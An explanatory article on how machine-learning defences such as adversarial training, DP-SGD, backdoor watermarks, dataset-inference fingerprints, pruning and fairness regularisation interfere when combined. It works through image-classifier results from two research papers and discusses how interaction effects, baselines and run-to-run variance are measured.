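# Interference between machine-learning defences

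## Which defences are combined, and what does each one change?

A machine-learning defence is a technique that reduces one specific risk, such as theft of the model, leakage of its training data or unfair treatment of a group of people. Developers can apply a defence to the data, the training, the finished model or the model's outputs. Researchers have designed most defences one at a time, but a model in real use faces several risks at once. Its owner therefore usually wants several defences, and these can conflict.

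The owner of a classifier that sorts photographs of faces by whether the person is under 30 might want it to classify photographs correctly even when someone has doctored them to fool it, to keep anyone from working out whose photographs it was trained on, and to make errors equally often for men and women. The owner might also want to be able to prove it if a competitor copies the model. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) built a nearly identical classifier from 11,852 small images in UTKFace, a public collection of faces, and tested eleven defences on it one by one. Without any defence, it correctly classified 80.28% of ordinary, unattacked test examples. This share is called clean accuracy, and most defences reduce it.

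### Where in the pipeline a defence acts

The pipeline is the sequence of steps that leads from collected data to a model in use. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, a software framework for chaining defences together and measuring the result, divide it into four stages and define each by what goes in and what comes out:

- Before training, a defence receives a dataset and returns a dataset.
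- During training, it receives a dataset and a model architecture (the layout of the network, with nothing learned yet) and returns a trained model.
- After training, it receives a trained model and a dataset and returns a modified model.
- At deployment, it receives a model and a dataset and returns a dataset. Here the defence works on the queries or the answers, or only analyses the model's behaviour.

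Duddu and colleagues use three stages and set some of the boundaries differently. They count fine-tuning as part of training, whereas Sharma and colleagues place it after training. They also put ownership tests and explanations after training instead of at deployment. The techniques are the same, but one paper's stage label for a technique does not always apply in the other.

### Adversarial training

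Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training builds resistance by training the network on images that already contain such changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

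Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to the image. It usually contains every change that alters no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount.

The inner maximisation is an attack. It starts from a point near the original image, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result leaves the permitted set, the procedure projects it back (the operator Π below), and then it repeats:

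$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step that uses the altered image instead of the original. The attack has to run again for each new batch because the parameters have changed since the last one. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

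The metric is robust accuracy, the share of adversarially altered test examples that the model classifies correctly. Higher is better, but weak attacks can inflate the score. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46% against their strongest attacks and 64% against weaker ones prepared without access to the network. Duddu and colleagues ran several versions of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and reported the lowest robust accuracy among them.

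### DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Take two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single record, say one person's photograph and its label. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in O] + \delta$$

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the image changes above, and ε is the privacy budget. A lower ε is more private, because when ε is small, training would have been about as likely to produce the same model without that person's photograph.

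Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced DP-SGD, which gets this guarantee by changing the individual training step. Each step draws a random group of B examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each. The gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to change the loss on that example fastest, together with the steepness of the change. DP-SGD then scales down any gradient longer than a threshold C, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the group size and updates the parameters with learning rate η:

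$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert_2 / C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\Big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$$

Clipping caps how far any one photograph can push the model, and the noise hides the push that remains.

Each training step leaks a little information about the data, and a procedure called the privacy accountant adds up the leakage over the whole run. For a run of 10,000 steps with groups of 1% of the data, noise σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 with their accountant, while the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run. So ε is an upper bound derived from the settings, and two values are comparable only if the accounting methods are comparable too.

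The clipping threshold scales the noise but is not used in the privacy accounting, as *Lap2* (2026) explains, so an owner can change it without changing ε. It still affects accuracy. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists it among the settings to which DP-SGD is highly sensitive, along with the noise level, learning rate, batch size and activation function.

Sharma and colleagues add a second privacy metric which, unlike the first, comes from testing the model. They run a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and score how well it separates members from non-members. A lower score is better for the defender.

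### Watermarks and fingerprints

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger pattern and a chosen label. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor as a watermark to prove who made a model. They gave random labels to 100 abstract images unrelated to the task, so that a swirl of colour, for example, was labelled "automobile". They then mixed two of these images into every training batch. To prove ownership of a suspect model, the owner shows that it returns the secret labels. The owner also deposits a cryptographic commitment in advance, which works like a sealed envelope and stops anyone from inventing a set of triggers after seeing the model.

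The metric is watermark accuracy, the share of trigger inputs that receive the owner's chosen label, and higher is better. On CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues measured 7.0% on an unmarked model and 100% on a marked one. The mark did not reduce measured clean accuracy, which was 93.42% without it and 93.81% with it.

Duddu and colleagues plant their model watermark more simply, by pasting a white five-by-five-pixel square onto 10% of the training images. They use the same patch for a data watermark, which marks the dataset instead of the model. A data watermark should expose a new model that someone trains from scratch on the marked images, whereas that model counts as independent under a model watermark. The data watermark's metric is the rate of successful detection, and higher is again better.

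A fingerprint also proves ownership, but by traits that the model already has. Dataset inference, from Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, exploits the tendency of training to push the training examples away from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. A stolen copy inherits some of this, since whatever it knows came from the same data. The test runs as follows:

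1. Measure how far an example lies from the boundary. With access only to the predicted labels, the tester adds a random change to the image, keeps going in the same direction until the label flips, and records the distance. Thirty such distances describe one example.
2. Train a small regression model on the owner's own classifier to tell the distances of private training examples from those of public ones.
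3. Apply it to the suspect model, using a few private examples and as many public ones, and compare the two sets of scores with a t-test.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the suspect model had no link to the private data. A lower p-value supports the owner's claim more strongly. With only ten private examples on CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues got a p-value around 10⁻²⁷ for a copy that a thief had fine-tuned, around 10⁻² for one that a thief had distilled using only synthetic queries, and 0.675 for an independent model. Duddu and colleagues accept an ownership claim when the p-value is below 0.05. For fingerprints, Sharma and colleagues instead report a confidence score, where higher is better.

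### Removing backdoors and outliers

The owner of the face classifier may also worry about backdoors that somebody else planted. Defences against these backdoors aim to lower the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Watermark accuracy is calculated the same way, but higher is better because the owner planted the trigger.

Fine-tuning continues training on poison-free data, in the hope that the link fades. Duddu and colleagues retrained only the last layers, on a clean random tenth of the training set. Pruning deletes parameters instead. Poisoned and clean inputs produce different activations inside the network, and these differences can be used to look for the parts that serve the backdoor. How much to delete is a matter of judgement. Duddu and colleagues tried pruning thresholds from 0.6 to 1.5 and kept the model that best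 combined high clean accuracy with low attack success.

Outlier removal acts earlier, on the dataset. A detector flags examples that look unlike the rest, by anomaly detection or by estimating how much each example contributes to the model, and the owner trains without them. One tool that Sharma and colleagues examined returned only a list of ones and zeros, one per example, which can't serve as a training dataset, so they had to add a step that deletes the flagged examples and passes on the rest. They score outlier defences by attack success rate or by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks true outliers above normal examples (higher is better). Removing outliers can lower clean accuracy, because rare but genuine examples contribute to it too.

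### Fairness regularisation and explanations

Fairness regularisation changes what the training minimises. To the ordinary loss it adds a penalty R that grows with unequal treatment, with a weight λ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Duddu and colleagues penalise violations of equalised odds. In the face example this means that, among people who really are under 30, men and women should have the same chance of the label "young", and likewise among people who are older. The metric is the gap between the two groups,

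$$P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid S=0, Y=y) - P(\hat Y=\hat y \mid S=1, Y=y),$$

where S is the person's sex, Y the true label and Ŷ the predicted one. Zero is ideal, so lower is better. Sharma and colleagues use demographic parity, which asks whether both groups receive the favourable label equally often whatever the truth, and they score it so that higher is better. The two can disagree. If the men in a dataset really are older than the women, a perfect classifier has no equalised-odds gap and still fails demographic parity.

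A feature-attribution explanation gives each input pixel a number for its contribution to the model's output. It counts as a defence because it can reveal discriminatory behaviour. Duddu and colleagues use DeepLift, which compares the image with a baseline, here an all-zero input. The pixel contributions should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. The metric, convergence delta, is the gap between that sum and the actual difference, so lower is better. It measures the explanation's internal consistency, not whether a person would learn anything from it. Sharma and colleagues call their explanation metric an error but mark higher values as better, so readers have to check which direction is better before comparing results.

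### What each defence does to the model

Duddu and colleagues sort defences by the scope of the change each one makes. A global change alters the whole model or transforms every training record, a local change affects particular records or predictions, and some defences change nothing. The table gives their results for each defence applied alone to the face classifier. They excluded outlier removal because earlier work had found that it was not robust.

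| Defence | Metric (better direction) | Without → with the defence | Clean accuracy with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Robust accuracy (higher) | 0% → 37.38% | 73.38% | Global |
| DP-SGD | ε (lower) | ∞ → 2.89 | 74.07% | Global |
| Fairness regularisation | Equalised-odds gap (lower) | 28.10 → 10.89 | 76.85% | Global |
| Fine-tuning | Attack success rate (lower) | 99.98% → 56.62% | 79.02% | Global |
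| Pruning | Attack success rate (lower) | 99.98% → 8.59% | 65.42% | Global |
| Backdoor watermark | Watermark accuracy (higher) | 100% with the mark | 79.79% | Local |
| Dataset inference | p-value (lower) | below 0.05 | Unchanged | None |
| Attribution | Convergence delta (lower) | 0.59 | Unchanged | None |

The watermark is "local" in that the owner edits only some of the training images, but the trained model then carries the trigger in its parameters, where a later defence can act on it. Dataset inference and attribution leave no such trace because they only query or analyse an existing model. Some watermarks also leave the owner's model unchanged. One that Duddu and colleagues tested falsifies 0.2% of the answers at deployment, so any copy that a thief trains on those answers carries the mark.

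Several of these defences give only limited protection. After adversarial training, the classifier still misclassifies more than 60% of the doctored faces. An ε of 2.89 allows one person's photograph to make some outcome of the training about 18 times more likely. Fine-tuning results varied so much over five runs (a standard deviation of nearly 38 points) that the average is a poor predictor of any single run. The ranking of the two backdoor removers reversed on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. Fine-tuning reduced attack success there to 9.94%, about chance level for ten classes, while pruning left it at 66.44%.

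## What counts as interference between two defences?

Interference is a change in a model's accuracy, or in how well one defence works, caused by adding another defence. Detecting it requires comparing the model that has both defences with a baseline, and different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions.

Duddu and colleagues trained a Fashion-MNIST classifier adversarially and then pruned it to remove a backdoor. Adversarial training alone raised robust accuracy from 7.96% to 76.59%, but adding pruning lowered it to 46.00%, undoing nearly half of the gain. The two defences together still did much better than no defence, so comparing them only with an undefended classifier would miss this loss. On the face classifier, adding pruning lowered robust accuracy from 37.38% to zero.

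### What to compare with

Comparing the combination with the no-defence baseline shows the owner whether the combination is worth having. It is a poor test for interference, because a strong defence that has lost half its effectiveness is still better than no defence.

A single-defence baseline is the same model with only one of the defences. Duddu and colleagues judge a combination by checking whether each defence's own metric is as good as in its single-defence baseline. If a metric falls between the single-defence and no-defence values, they count the pair as a conflict, though they add that the defence can still be useful.

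Sharma and colleagues instead compare the full combination with a matched combination (the "prime") that leaves out only the defence under study, so the difference shows what that defence changed. With two defences, the matched combination is the other defence alone, but with three it can help identify which defence caused a problem. In Duddu and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, the convergence delta of the attribution explanations worsened from 0.12 with attribution alone to 0.96 when they added adversarial training and the watermark that falsifies a few answers at deployment. With adversarial training but no watermark, it was 0.22, so most of the rise came with the watermark. This is a single result, and on the faces the same watermark only moved the value from 0.15 to 0.17.

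A combination is in conflict if at least one metric that counts gets materially worse, and compatible if none does. Some papers say "aligned" for compatible. (How large a change has to be before it is more than noise is a question of thresholds.)

Duddu and colleagues also define conflict by its cause. Either the earlier defence, such as a backdoor watermark, relies on a weakness that the later one removes, or the later defence overwrites the earlier one's changes. These causes help predict conflicts but are too narrow to define them. The dataset inference fingerprint stopped working on a face classifier trained with fairness regularisation, where its p-value was 0.68, far above the 0.05 limit. Neither cause applies, since fairness regularisation relies on no weakness and the fingerprint changes nothing in the model. Duddu and colleagues accept that their two causes may not be the only ones.

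### The interaction contrast

A loss of clean accuracy that a defence causes on its own does not count as interference. DP-SGD alone lowered the face classifier's accuracy to about 74%, so if a combination that includes DP-SGD also scores 74%, the other defence may have done no harm.

A factorial experiment separates the two effects by testing each treatment on and off in every combination. For two defences A and B that means four models, and the interaction contrast for a metric m is

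$$I(A,B) = m(A,B) - m(A) - m(B) + m(\text{none})$$

The effect of adding B is m(A,B) − m(A) for a model that already has A, and m(B) − m(none) for an undefended model. The contrast is the difference between these two effects, and it stays the same if A and B are swapped.

Suppose an undefended classifier has 90% clean accuracy, A alone lowers it by four points, and B alone lowers it by five. The table shows three invented outcomes for using both together.

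| | None | A | B | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs add up | 90 | 86 | 85 | 81 | 0 |
| Costs compound | 90 | 86 | 85 | 76 | −5 |
| Costs overlap | 90 | 86 | 85 | 85 | +4 |

When the losses from the two defences simply add up, the contrast is 81 − 86 − 85 + 90 = 0, so there is no interference. The combined model may still not be good enough. An owner who needs at least 83% has to reject it, because the two separate losses total nine points and leave it at 81%.

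The accuracy losses from two defences may overlap in some pairs. On the face classifier, fairness regularisation alone lowered clean accuracy by 3.43 points and pruning alone lowered it by 14.86, but the two together lowered it by 13.55, a contrast of +4.74. However, accuracy varied by more than three points between runs for both pruned models, so this contrast could be partly due to chance.

For protection metrics, the formula often reduces to a comparison with the single-defence baseline. If pruning alone does not change robust accuracy, for example, then m(B) and m(none) cancel, and the contrast equals m(A,B) − m(A). This simplification fails for clean accuracy, which most defences change.

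The contrast doesn't work for the privacy budget, which is infinite without differential privacy. It also assumes that the effects of defences that don't interact will add. If two backdoor removers each cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% alone, and to 25% together, each still halves the rate it is given, so they don't interact when effects are measured as ratios. Yet the contrast is 25 − 50 − 50 + 100 = +25, which counts as harmful for a metric where lower is better.

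### Beneficial interference

Interference can also help. Sharma and colleagues found that removing outliers before adversarial training improved both robust accuracy and the outlier detector's score, each by more than 5%. They do not propose a mechanism. The gain in the detector's score is puzzling, since the detector finishes running before the training starts.

They also report that two defences against adversarial inputs, one applied during training and one after it, gave much better robust accuracy together than either did alone. The combination helps the model's owner, but this is a weaker finding than a positive contrast. If robust accuracy were 10% with no defence, 50% with A, 40% with B and 60% with both, the pair would beat each defence alone, but the contrast would be −20 points because B adds 30 points to an undefended model and only 10 to one that already has A. Sharma and colleagues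 publish the direction and rough size of the changes but not the four values, so readers can't tell whether the contrast was positive.

Duddu and colleagues describe two ways one defence can help another. The first defence may reduce the risk that the second targets. For example, DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example, including poisoned ones. Or the first defence may make the second unnecessary, as when hiding a sensitive attribute such as sex from attackers also makes the model treat the groups alike.

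A high score can also be misleading. The Fashion-MNIST classifier that lost 31 points of robust accuracy to pruning had a clean accuracy of 90.39%, above the 86.93% and 86.48% of the two single-defence models. The contrast for clean accuracy is almost +8. The most likely explanation is that pruning undid part of the adversarial training, which restored some of the clean accuracy that the training had reduced.

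### Side effects on other risks

A defence can also change a risk that nobody is defending against. For example, adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to membership inference. In *SoK*, a systematisation of earlier findings, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) call this an unintended interaction. It can happen in a model with only one defence. It becomes interference if the owner adds a defence against membership inference that then works less well than it would have alone.

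They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation lie behind these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. For a record $(x_i, y_i)$ in a training set S, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained on } S] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i]$$

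A value near one means that the model gets this record right only because it trained on it.

The systematisation lists factors that push overfitting and memorisation up or down:

- In the data, these are the number of records, the share of rare classes, the number of input attributes, and how far the model relies on attributes that stay informative when the data change.
- In the training, they are the smoothness of the loss, the distance of the training records from the decision boundary, and how easily an observer can tell datasets, groups or models apart from the outputs.
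- In the model, the factor is capacity, roughly the number of parameters.

Asokan's lecture slides, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, give a rule for using these factors to guess how a defence will affect a risk. If an effective defence and a higher risk are both associated with more of a shared factor, or both with less of it, the defence should raise the risk. If one is associated with more of the factor and the other with less, the defence should lower the risk.

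Model capacity is a simple example. Adversarial training needs more capacity, and larger models generally memorise more, which makes membership inference easier. So the rule predicts that adversarial training raises the risk of membership inference, as experiments have found. But the rule is based on correlations. When factors predict opposite effects, the researcher has to decide which one dominates, and the answer may depend on the attack.

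Two defences can be compatible even if one is known to raise a risk that the other reduces. In their later work on combinations, Duddu and colleagues considered rejecting every such pair, but decided against it because the rule would discard pairs that work. One of their examples is combining explanations with a model watermark. On the face classifier, the backdoor watermark's accuracy was 99.96% alongside attribution, compared with 100% alone, and the convergence delta improved from 0.59 to 0.02.

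### Defences that cannot be chained

Two defences sometimes fail together because their software is incompatible. Sharma and colleagues call a tool structurally composable if it can take its input from the previous step and pass a usable output to the next. Qualitative composability means that the connected defences also keep working without a serious loss. Interference applies only to defences that already connect, because m(A,B) can't be measured without a working combination.

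Of the 35 published defences that Sharma and colleagues examined, 11 had no public code and another six had bugs that nobody could repair. They eventually brought 11 defences into their framework. They left out the original adversarial-training code by Mądry and colleagues because its software framework was incompatible with the other tools, and used a different version instead. That exclusion isn't evidence that adversarial training interferes with other defences.

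Duddu and colleagues left ten of their pairs of defences untested, including adversarial training with DP-SGD. They did so because both defences in each pair act during training, and there is no standard way to run two unmodified training procedures at once.

It isn't always easy to tell interference from a software problem. Sharma and colleagues let each defence keep the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) that its designers chose. If two defences use different optimisers and a metric gets worse, they count this as interference. Some of the conflicts they report could therefore come from the settings, and tuning the two defences together might remove them.

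### Does lost accuracy count?

Researchers disagree about whether a drop in clean accuracy should count as interference. Asokan's slides give a definition from his earlier work with Sebastian Szyller, in which two techniques conflict if combining them lowers either one's own metric or the model's accuracy too much. Duddu and colleagues, including Asokan, later left accuracy out. Def\Con, their method for predicting conflicts without running the combination, assesses only whether each defence keeps its effect. Sharma and colleagues include clean accuracy again, alongside the protection metrics.

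The choice matters when DP-SGD is combined with the watermark that falsifies a few answers. On the face classifier, ε stayed at 2.89, and watermark accuracy was 79.05%, against 78.10% for the watermark alone. Both protections survived, so the pair passes Duddu and colleagues' test. But clean accuracy was 74.62%, 6.20 points below the watermarked model without DP-SGD. Sharma and colleagues treat a drop of more than 5% as severe, so under their rule adding DP-SGD creates a conflict.

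The contrast is 74.62 − 74.07 − 80.82 + 80.28 = 0.01, so practically all of the loss comes from DP-SGD alone. The pattern is the same on Fashion-MNIST, with a drop of 3.73 points and a contrast of 0.42. Sharma and colleagues' rule also gives a different answer if one studies the watermark instead, since adding it to the DP-SGD model does not reduce accuracy. As a partial remedy, they trace each drop back to the smallest combination that shows it, which here would be DP-SGD on its own.

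There is a good case for keeping accuracy separate. Duddu and colleagues point out that nobody can yet predict well how a combination of defences will affect accuracy, and that an acceptable loss depends on the application. But a useless model can score perfectly on protection metrics, as when a classifier labels every face "young" and so has an equalised-odds gap of zero.

Duddu and colleagues therefore also define a combination as "viable" if it is compatible and its accuracy is at most slightly below that of the worse single-defence model. They report no combination that was compatible but not viable. However, their account is inconsistent, because they describe three combinations as less accurate and already ruled out, although in their results all three are compatible and lose almost no accuracy.

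DP-SGD with the watermark also passes this test, because its accuracy of 74.62% is slightly above the 74.07% of DP-SGD alone. The invented classifier, where the accuracy losses from the two defences just add up, would probably fail the test even though its defences don't interfere, because its 81% accuracy is four points below that of the worse single-defence model.

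## How is interference measured across several metrics?

Adding a defence can improve one metric and damage another, so measuring interference means recording all the metrics for every combination. Sharma and colleagues store each result as a pair (C, M). C is the combination, written in the order in which the defences run. M is the metric vector:

$$M = \{\mathrm{Acc}, m_1, \ldots, m_n\}$$

Results are recorded as a vector in which Acc is clean accuracy and the other entries are protection metrics, such as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Each entry is compared with the same entry in the vector for the matched combination. A change below 2% counts as negligible, one between 2% and 5% as moderate, and one above 5% as severe. The changes are also classed as improvements, losses or a mixture, and a graph of related combinations is used to find the smallest combination that shows the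 change.

Sharma and colleagues don't specify whether these limits are percentage points or shares of the baseline value, and the choice can change how a loss is classified. If robust accuracy falls from 37.38% to 36.38%, the loss is negligible in percentage points (1) but moderate as a share of the baseline (2.7%). For metrics that aren't percentages, such as the privacy budget, only a share of the baseline makes sense.

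The lower limit is also rather low. When Sharma and colleagues check whether a published defence still works, they accept results within 3% of the original, because results typically vary that much from run to run. A change of 2.5% counts as moderate interference, even though rerunning the same experiment could produce it.

Duddu and colleagues set no numerical limit on how much worse a metric may be than its single-defence baseline, and they count a pair of defences as conflicting after a single failure on one dataset. On the face dataset, the watermark that falsifies a few answers scored 78.10% alone and 62.26% when combined with a data watermark, which they counted as a conflict. Tuning both defences raised the score to 70.19%, and they considered the conflict resolved. Under the 5% rule, the remaining loss of nearly eight points would still be severe.

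### Adversarial training followed by pruning

The table gives Duddu and colleagues' results for a classifier that they trained adversarially and then pruned to remove a backdoor. Each entry is the mean ± standard deviation over five runs.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | Pruning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | | |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 90.97 ± 0.18 | 86.93 ± 0.23 | 86.48 ± 2.35 | 90.39 ± 0.63 |
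| Robust accuracy (%) | 7.96 ± 1.24 | 76.59 ± 0.28 | missing | 46.00 ± 1.02 |
| Attack success (%) | 99.95 ± 0.04 | missing | 66.44 ± 21.30 | 79.68 ± 10.25 |
| **Faces (UTKFace)** | | | | |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 80.28 ± 1.26 | 73.38 ± 1.15 | 65.42 ± 3.27 | 80.28 ± 0.39 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 37.38 ± 1.30 | missing | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Attack success (%) | 99.98 ± 0.05 | missing | 8.59 ± 16.41 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

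If pruning is the defence under study, the matched combination is adversarial training alone. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning raised clean accuracy by 3.46 points and lowered robust accuracy by 30.59 points. If the limits are read as percentage points, these are a moderate improvement and a severe loss, so the pair is in conflict. On the face dataset, pruning raised clean accuracy by 6.90 points and eliminated the entire gain in robust accuracy.

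The interaction contrast for clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is

$$I = 90.39 - 86.93 - 86.48 + 90.97 = +7.95$$

Each defence alone lowers clean accuracy by more than four points, but the two together lower it by only about half a point. On the face data, the contrast is 80.28 − 73.38 − 65.42 + 80.28 = +21.76, and the model with both defences is exactly as accurate as the undefended one. An owner who looked only at clean accuracy would conclude that the two defences work very well together.

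Nobody can compute the contrast for robust accuracy from these results, because Duddu and colleagues don't report the robust accuracy of a model with pruning alone. Calling the missing value r gives, for Fashion-MNIST,

$$I = 46.00 - 76.59 - r + 7.96 = -22.63 - r$$

Since r can't be negative, the contrast is −22.63 or worse, and −37.38 or worse on the faces. The direction of the interference is therefore clear, but its size is uncertain.

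Duddu and colleagues tested four strengths of adversarial training and a range of pruning thresholds, but no setting removed the conflict. They suspect that the parameters that store the backdoor overlap with those the model uses to resist adversarial images, so deleting the first set also deletes the second.

The way they chose the pruning threshold may have made the loss larger. For pruning alone, they looked for high clean accuracy and low attack success, without considering robust accuracy. If they applied the same rule to the pair, it would have favoured models that had lost their robustness, since such models are often more accurate on clean images. The failed search suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

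### Differences between runs

Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same procedure give different models. For a contrast built from four means over n runs each, the standard error is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\frac{s_{AB}^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_0^2}{n-1}}$$

where the s terms are the standard deviations of the four models, and n − 1 instead of n corrects for the small number of runs. For clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST this comes to about 1.2 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce a contrast of 7.95. The rise in attack success from 66.44% to 79.68% is a different matter. Its standard error is almost 12 points, nearly as large as the rise itself, so these runs can't show whether adversarial training made pruning less effective.

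Fine-tuning on the faces is the worst case. It left attack success at 56.62 ± 37.83%, and a conventional 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from about 4% to past 100%. Duddu and colleagues also measured fine-tuning alongside defences that don't alter the model at all, which in effect repeats the same experiment:

| Fine-tuning on the faces, combined with | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.62 ± 37.83 |
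| Dataset inference | 56.09 ± 12.98 |
| Attribution | 44.35 ± 30.07 |
| Watermark on 0.2% of answers | 38.90 ± 38.73 |
| Attribution and that watermark | 66.74 ± 12.11 |

The five means should be practically equal, but they differ by up to 28 points. Under the 5% rule, attribution would appear to make fine-tuning much more effective, even though attribution only reads the finished model.

Such a wide spread suggests that fine-tuning removes the backdoor in some runs and barely affects it in others, in which case the mean describes hardly any actual model. For example, the data watermark's detection rate after fine-tuning on the faces was 80.00 ± 40.00%. Five rates between 0% and 100% can have that mean and standard deviation only if four are 100% and one is 0%. Reporting that detection failed in one run out of five would be more useful than reporting an average of 80%.

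Sharma and colleagues' framework can repeat each combination with different random seeds, but their published tables give only verdicts and the direction and rough size of each change. They don't show how much results vary between seeds. Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations on several metrics each, and with so many comparisons, some will cross a 2% limit by chance.

### Baselines that move

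Random variation can't explain every odd result. Duddu and colleagues also tested a watermark that the owner embeds by changing the training loss. When they added attribution explanations to the watermarked model on Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 80.87 ± 0.88% to 86.94 ± 0.50%, and watermark accuracy rose from 85.61% to 98.24%.

An explanation method can't cause this accuracy gain, because it doesn't change the model. The gain is about twelve times its standard error, so chance variation between runs is not a plausible cause either. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, perhaps a training setting or the code version. A contrast computed from these figures would show a beneficial interaction of six points that doesn't exist.

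The pruning example may have the same problem. When Duddu and colleagues combined adversarial training with the watermark that falsifies 0.2% of the answers, clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 86.93% to 90.38%. That watermark doesn't change the owner's model, so accuracy should have stayed almost the same. The 3.45-point gain nearly matches the 3.46 points that seemed to come from pruning. A difference in set-up could therefore explain part of the +7.95 contrast.

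The loss of robust accuracy is a safer finding, because robust accuracy rose slightly with the watermark, to 80.43%, but fell to 46.00% with pruning. The contrast of +21.76 on the faces is also more credible, because adding the watermark barely changed clean accuracy there.

Even the no-defence baseline probably comes from two models. Duddu and colleagues use the same white square, on the same share of the images, for both the attacker's backdoor and the owner's watermark. On Fashion-MNIST without any defence, marked images received the attacker's label 99.95% of the time and the owner's label 9.98% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. One model could hardly produce both results, so the first figure presumably comes from a model trained on poisoned images and the second from one trained on clean images.

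It is unclear which of the two models had the clean accuracy of 90.97%. If it was the clean model, the watermarked model's 90.15% would be a better baseline for the pruning example, because that model was trained on images with the same white square. The contrast would then be +7.13, so the conclusion would still hold.

The Fashion-MNIST results for pruning combined with attribution and the answer-falsifying watermark look like a copying error, because they are identical to those for fine-tuning combined with the same two defences. If they are correct, adding these two defences to pruning cuts attack success from 66.44% to 9.81%.

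An experimenter can prevent some of these problems by reusing the trained model. Sharma and colleagues' framework stores the result of every step, so when two combinations begin with the same steps, it trains the shared part only once. Adding an explanation then can't change clean accuracy, because both measurements use the same model. But if that model happens to be unusually good or bad, the error affects every combination built on it, so repeated runs with new seeds are still necessary.

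### Weak attacks

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. An attack can miss harmful changes to the input, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true one. This is especially troublesome when defences are combined, because the second defence may disturb the gradients that the attack follows without making the model more robust. The attack then fails more often, and the resulting rise in measured robust accuracy looks like beneficial interference.

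Duddu and colleagues adjusted the attacks separately for each defence and each combination, using a published list of signs that an attack isn't working properly. They varied the loss that the attack tries to raise, started from random points, and for some versions averaged over random transformations. One of the losses doesn't work with only two classes, so they ran two versions of the attack on the face dataset, which has two classes, and four on Fashion-MNIST. This makes comparisons of robust accuracy between the two datasets less reliable.

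Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy as well as resistance to attack, because an image that the model gets wrong without an attack usually counts as wrong under attack too. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on models that several data owners train together, states more generally that a model's baseline accuracy heavily distorts most robustness metrics. If a second defence lowers clean accuracy by ten points, robust accuracy may fall just because the model gets fewer images right to begin with.

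Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly corrects for differences in clean accuracy. For the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST model, the ratio is 76.59 / 86.93, or 88%, before pruning and 46.00 / 90.39, or 51%, after. The correction makes the loss of robustness look larger here because pruning raised clean accuracy.

Each entry in the metric vector is also measured against one attacker at a time. Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no new kind of attack that the individual defences miss, which may be too optimistic. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary by the research group behind Def\Con, describes attackers who help each other, for example when one poisons the training data and so makes it easier for another to find out whose records are in it. A model could do well on every metric and still be vulnerable to the two attacks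 combined.

### The privacy budget and privacy attacks

Adding the answer-falsifying watermark to DP-SGD necessarily left the privacy budget ε on the face data at 2.89. The privacy accountant calculates ε from the training settings, which did not change. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, no computation on the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private records again. An unchanged ε is therefore no evidence that two defences work well together.

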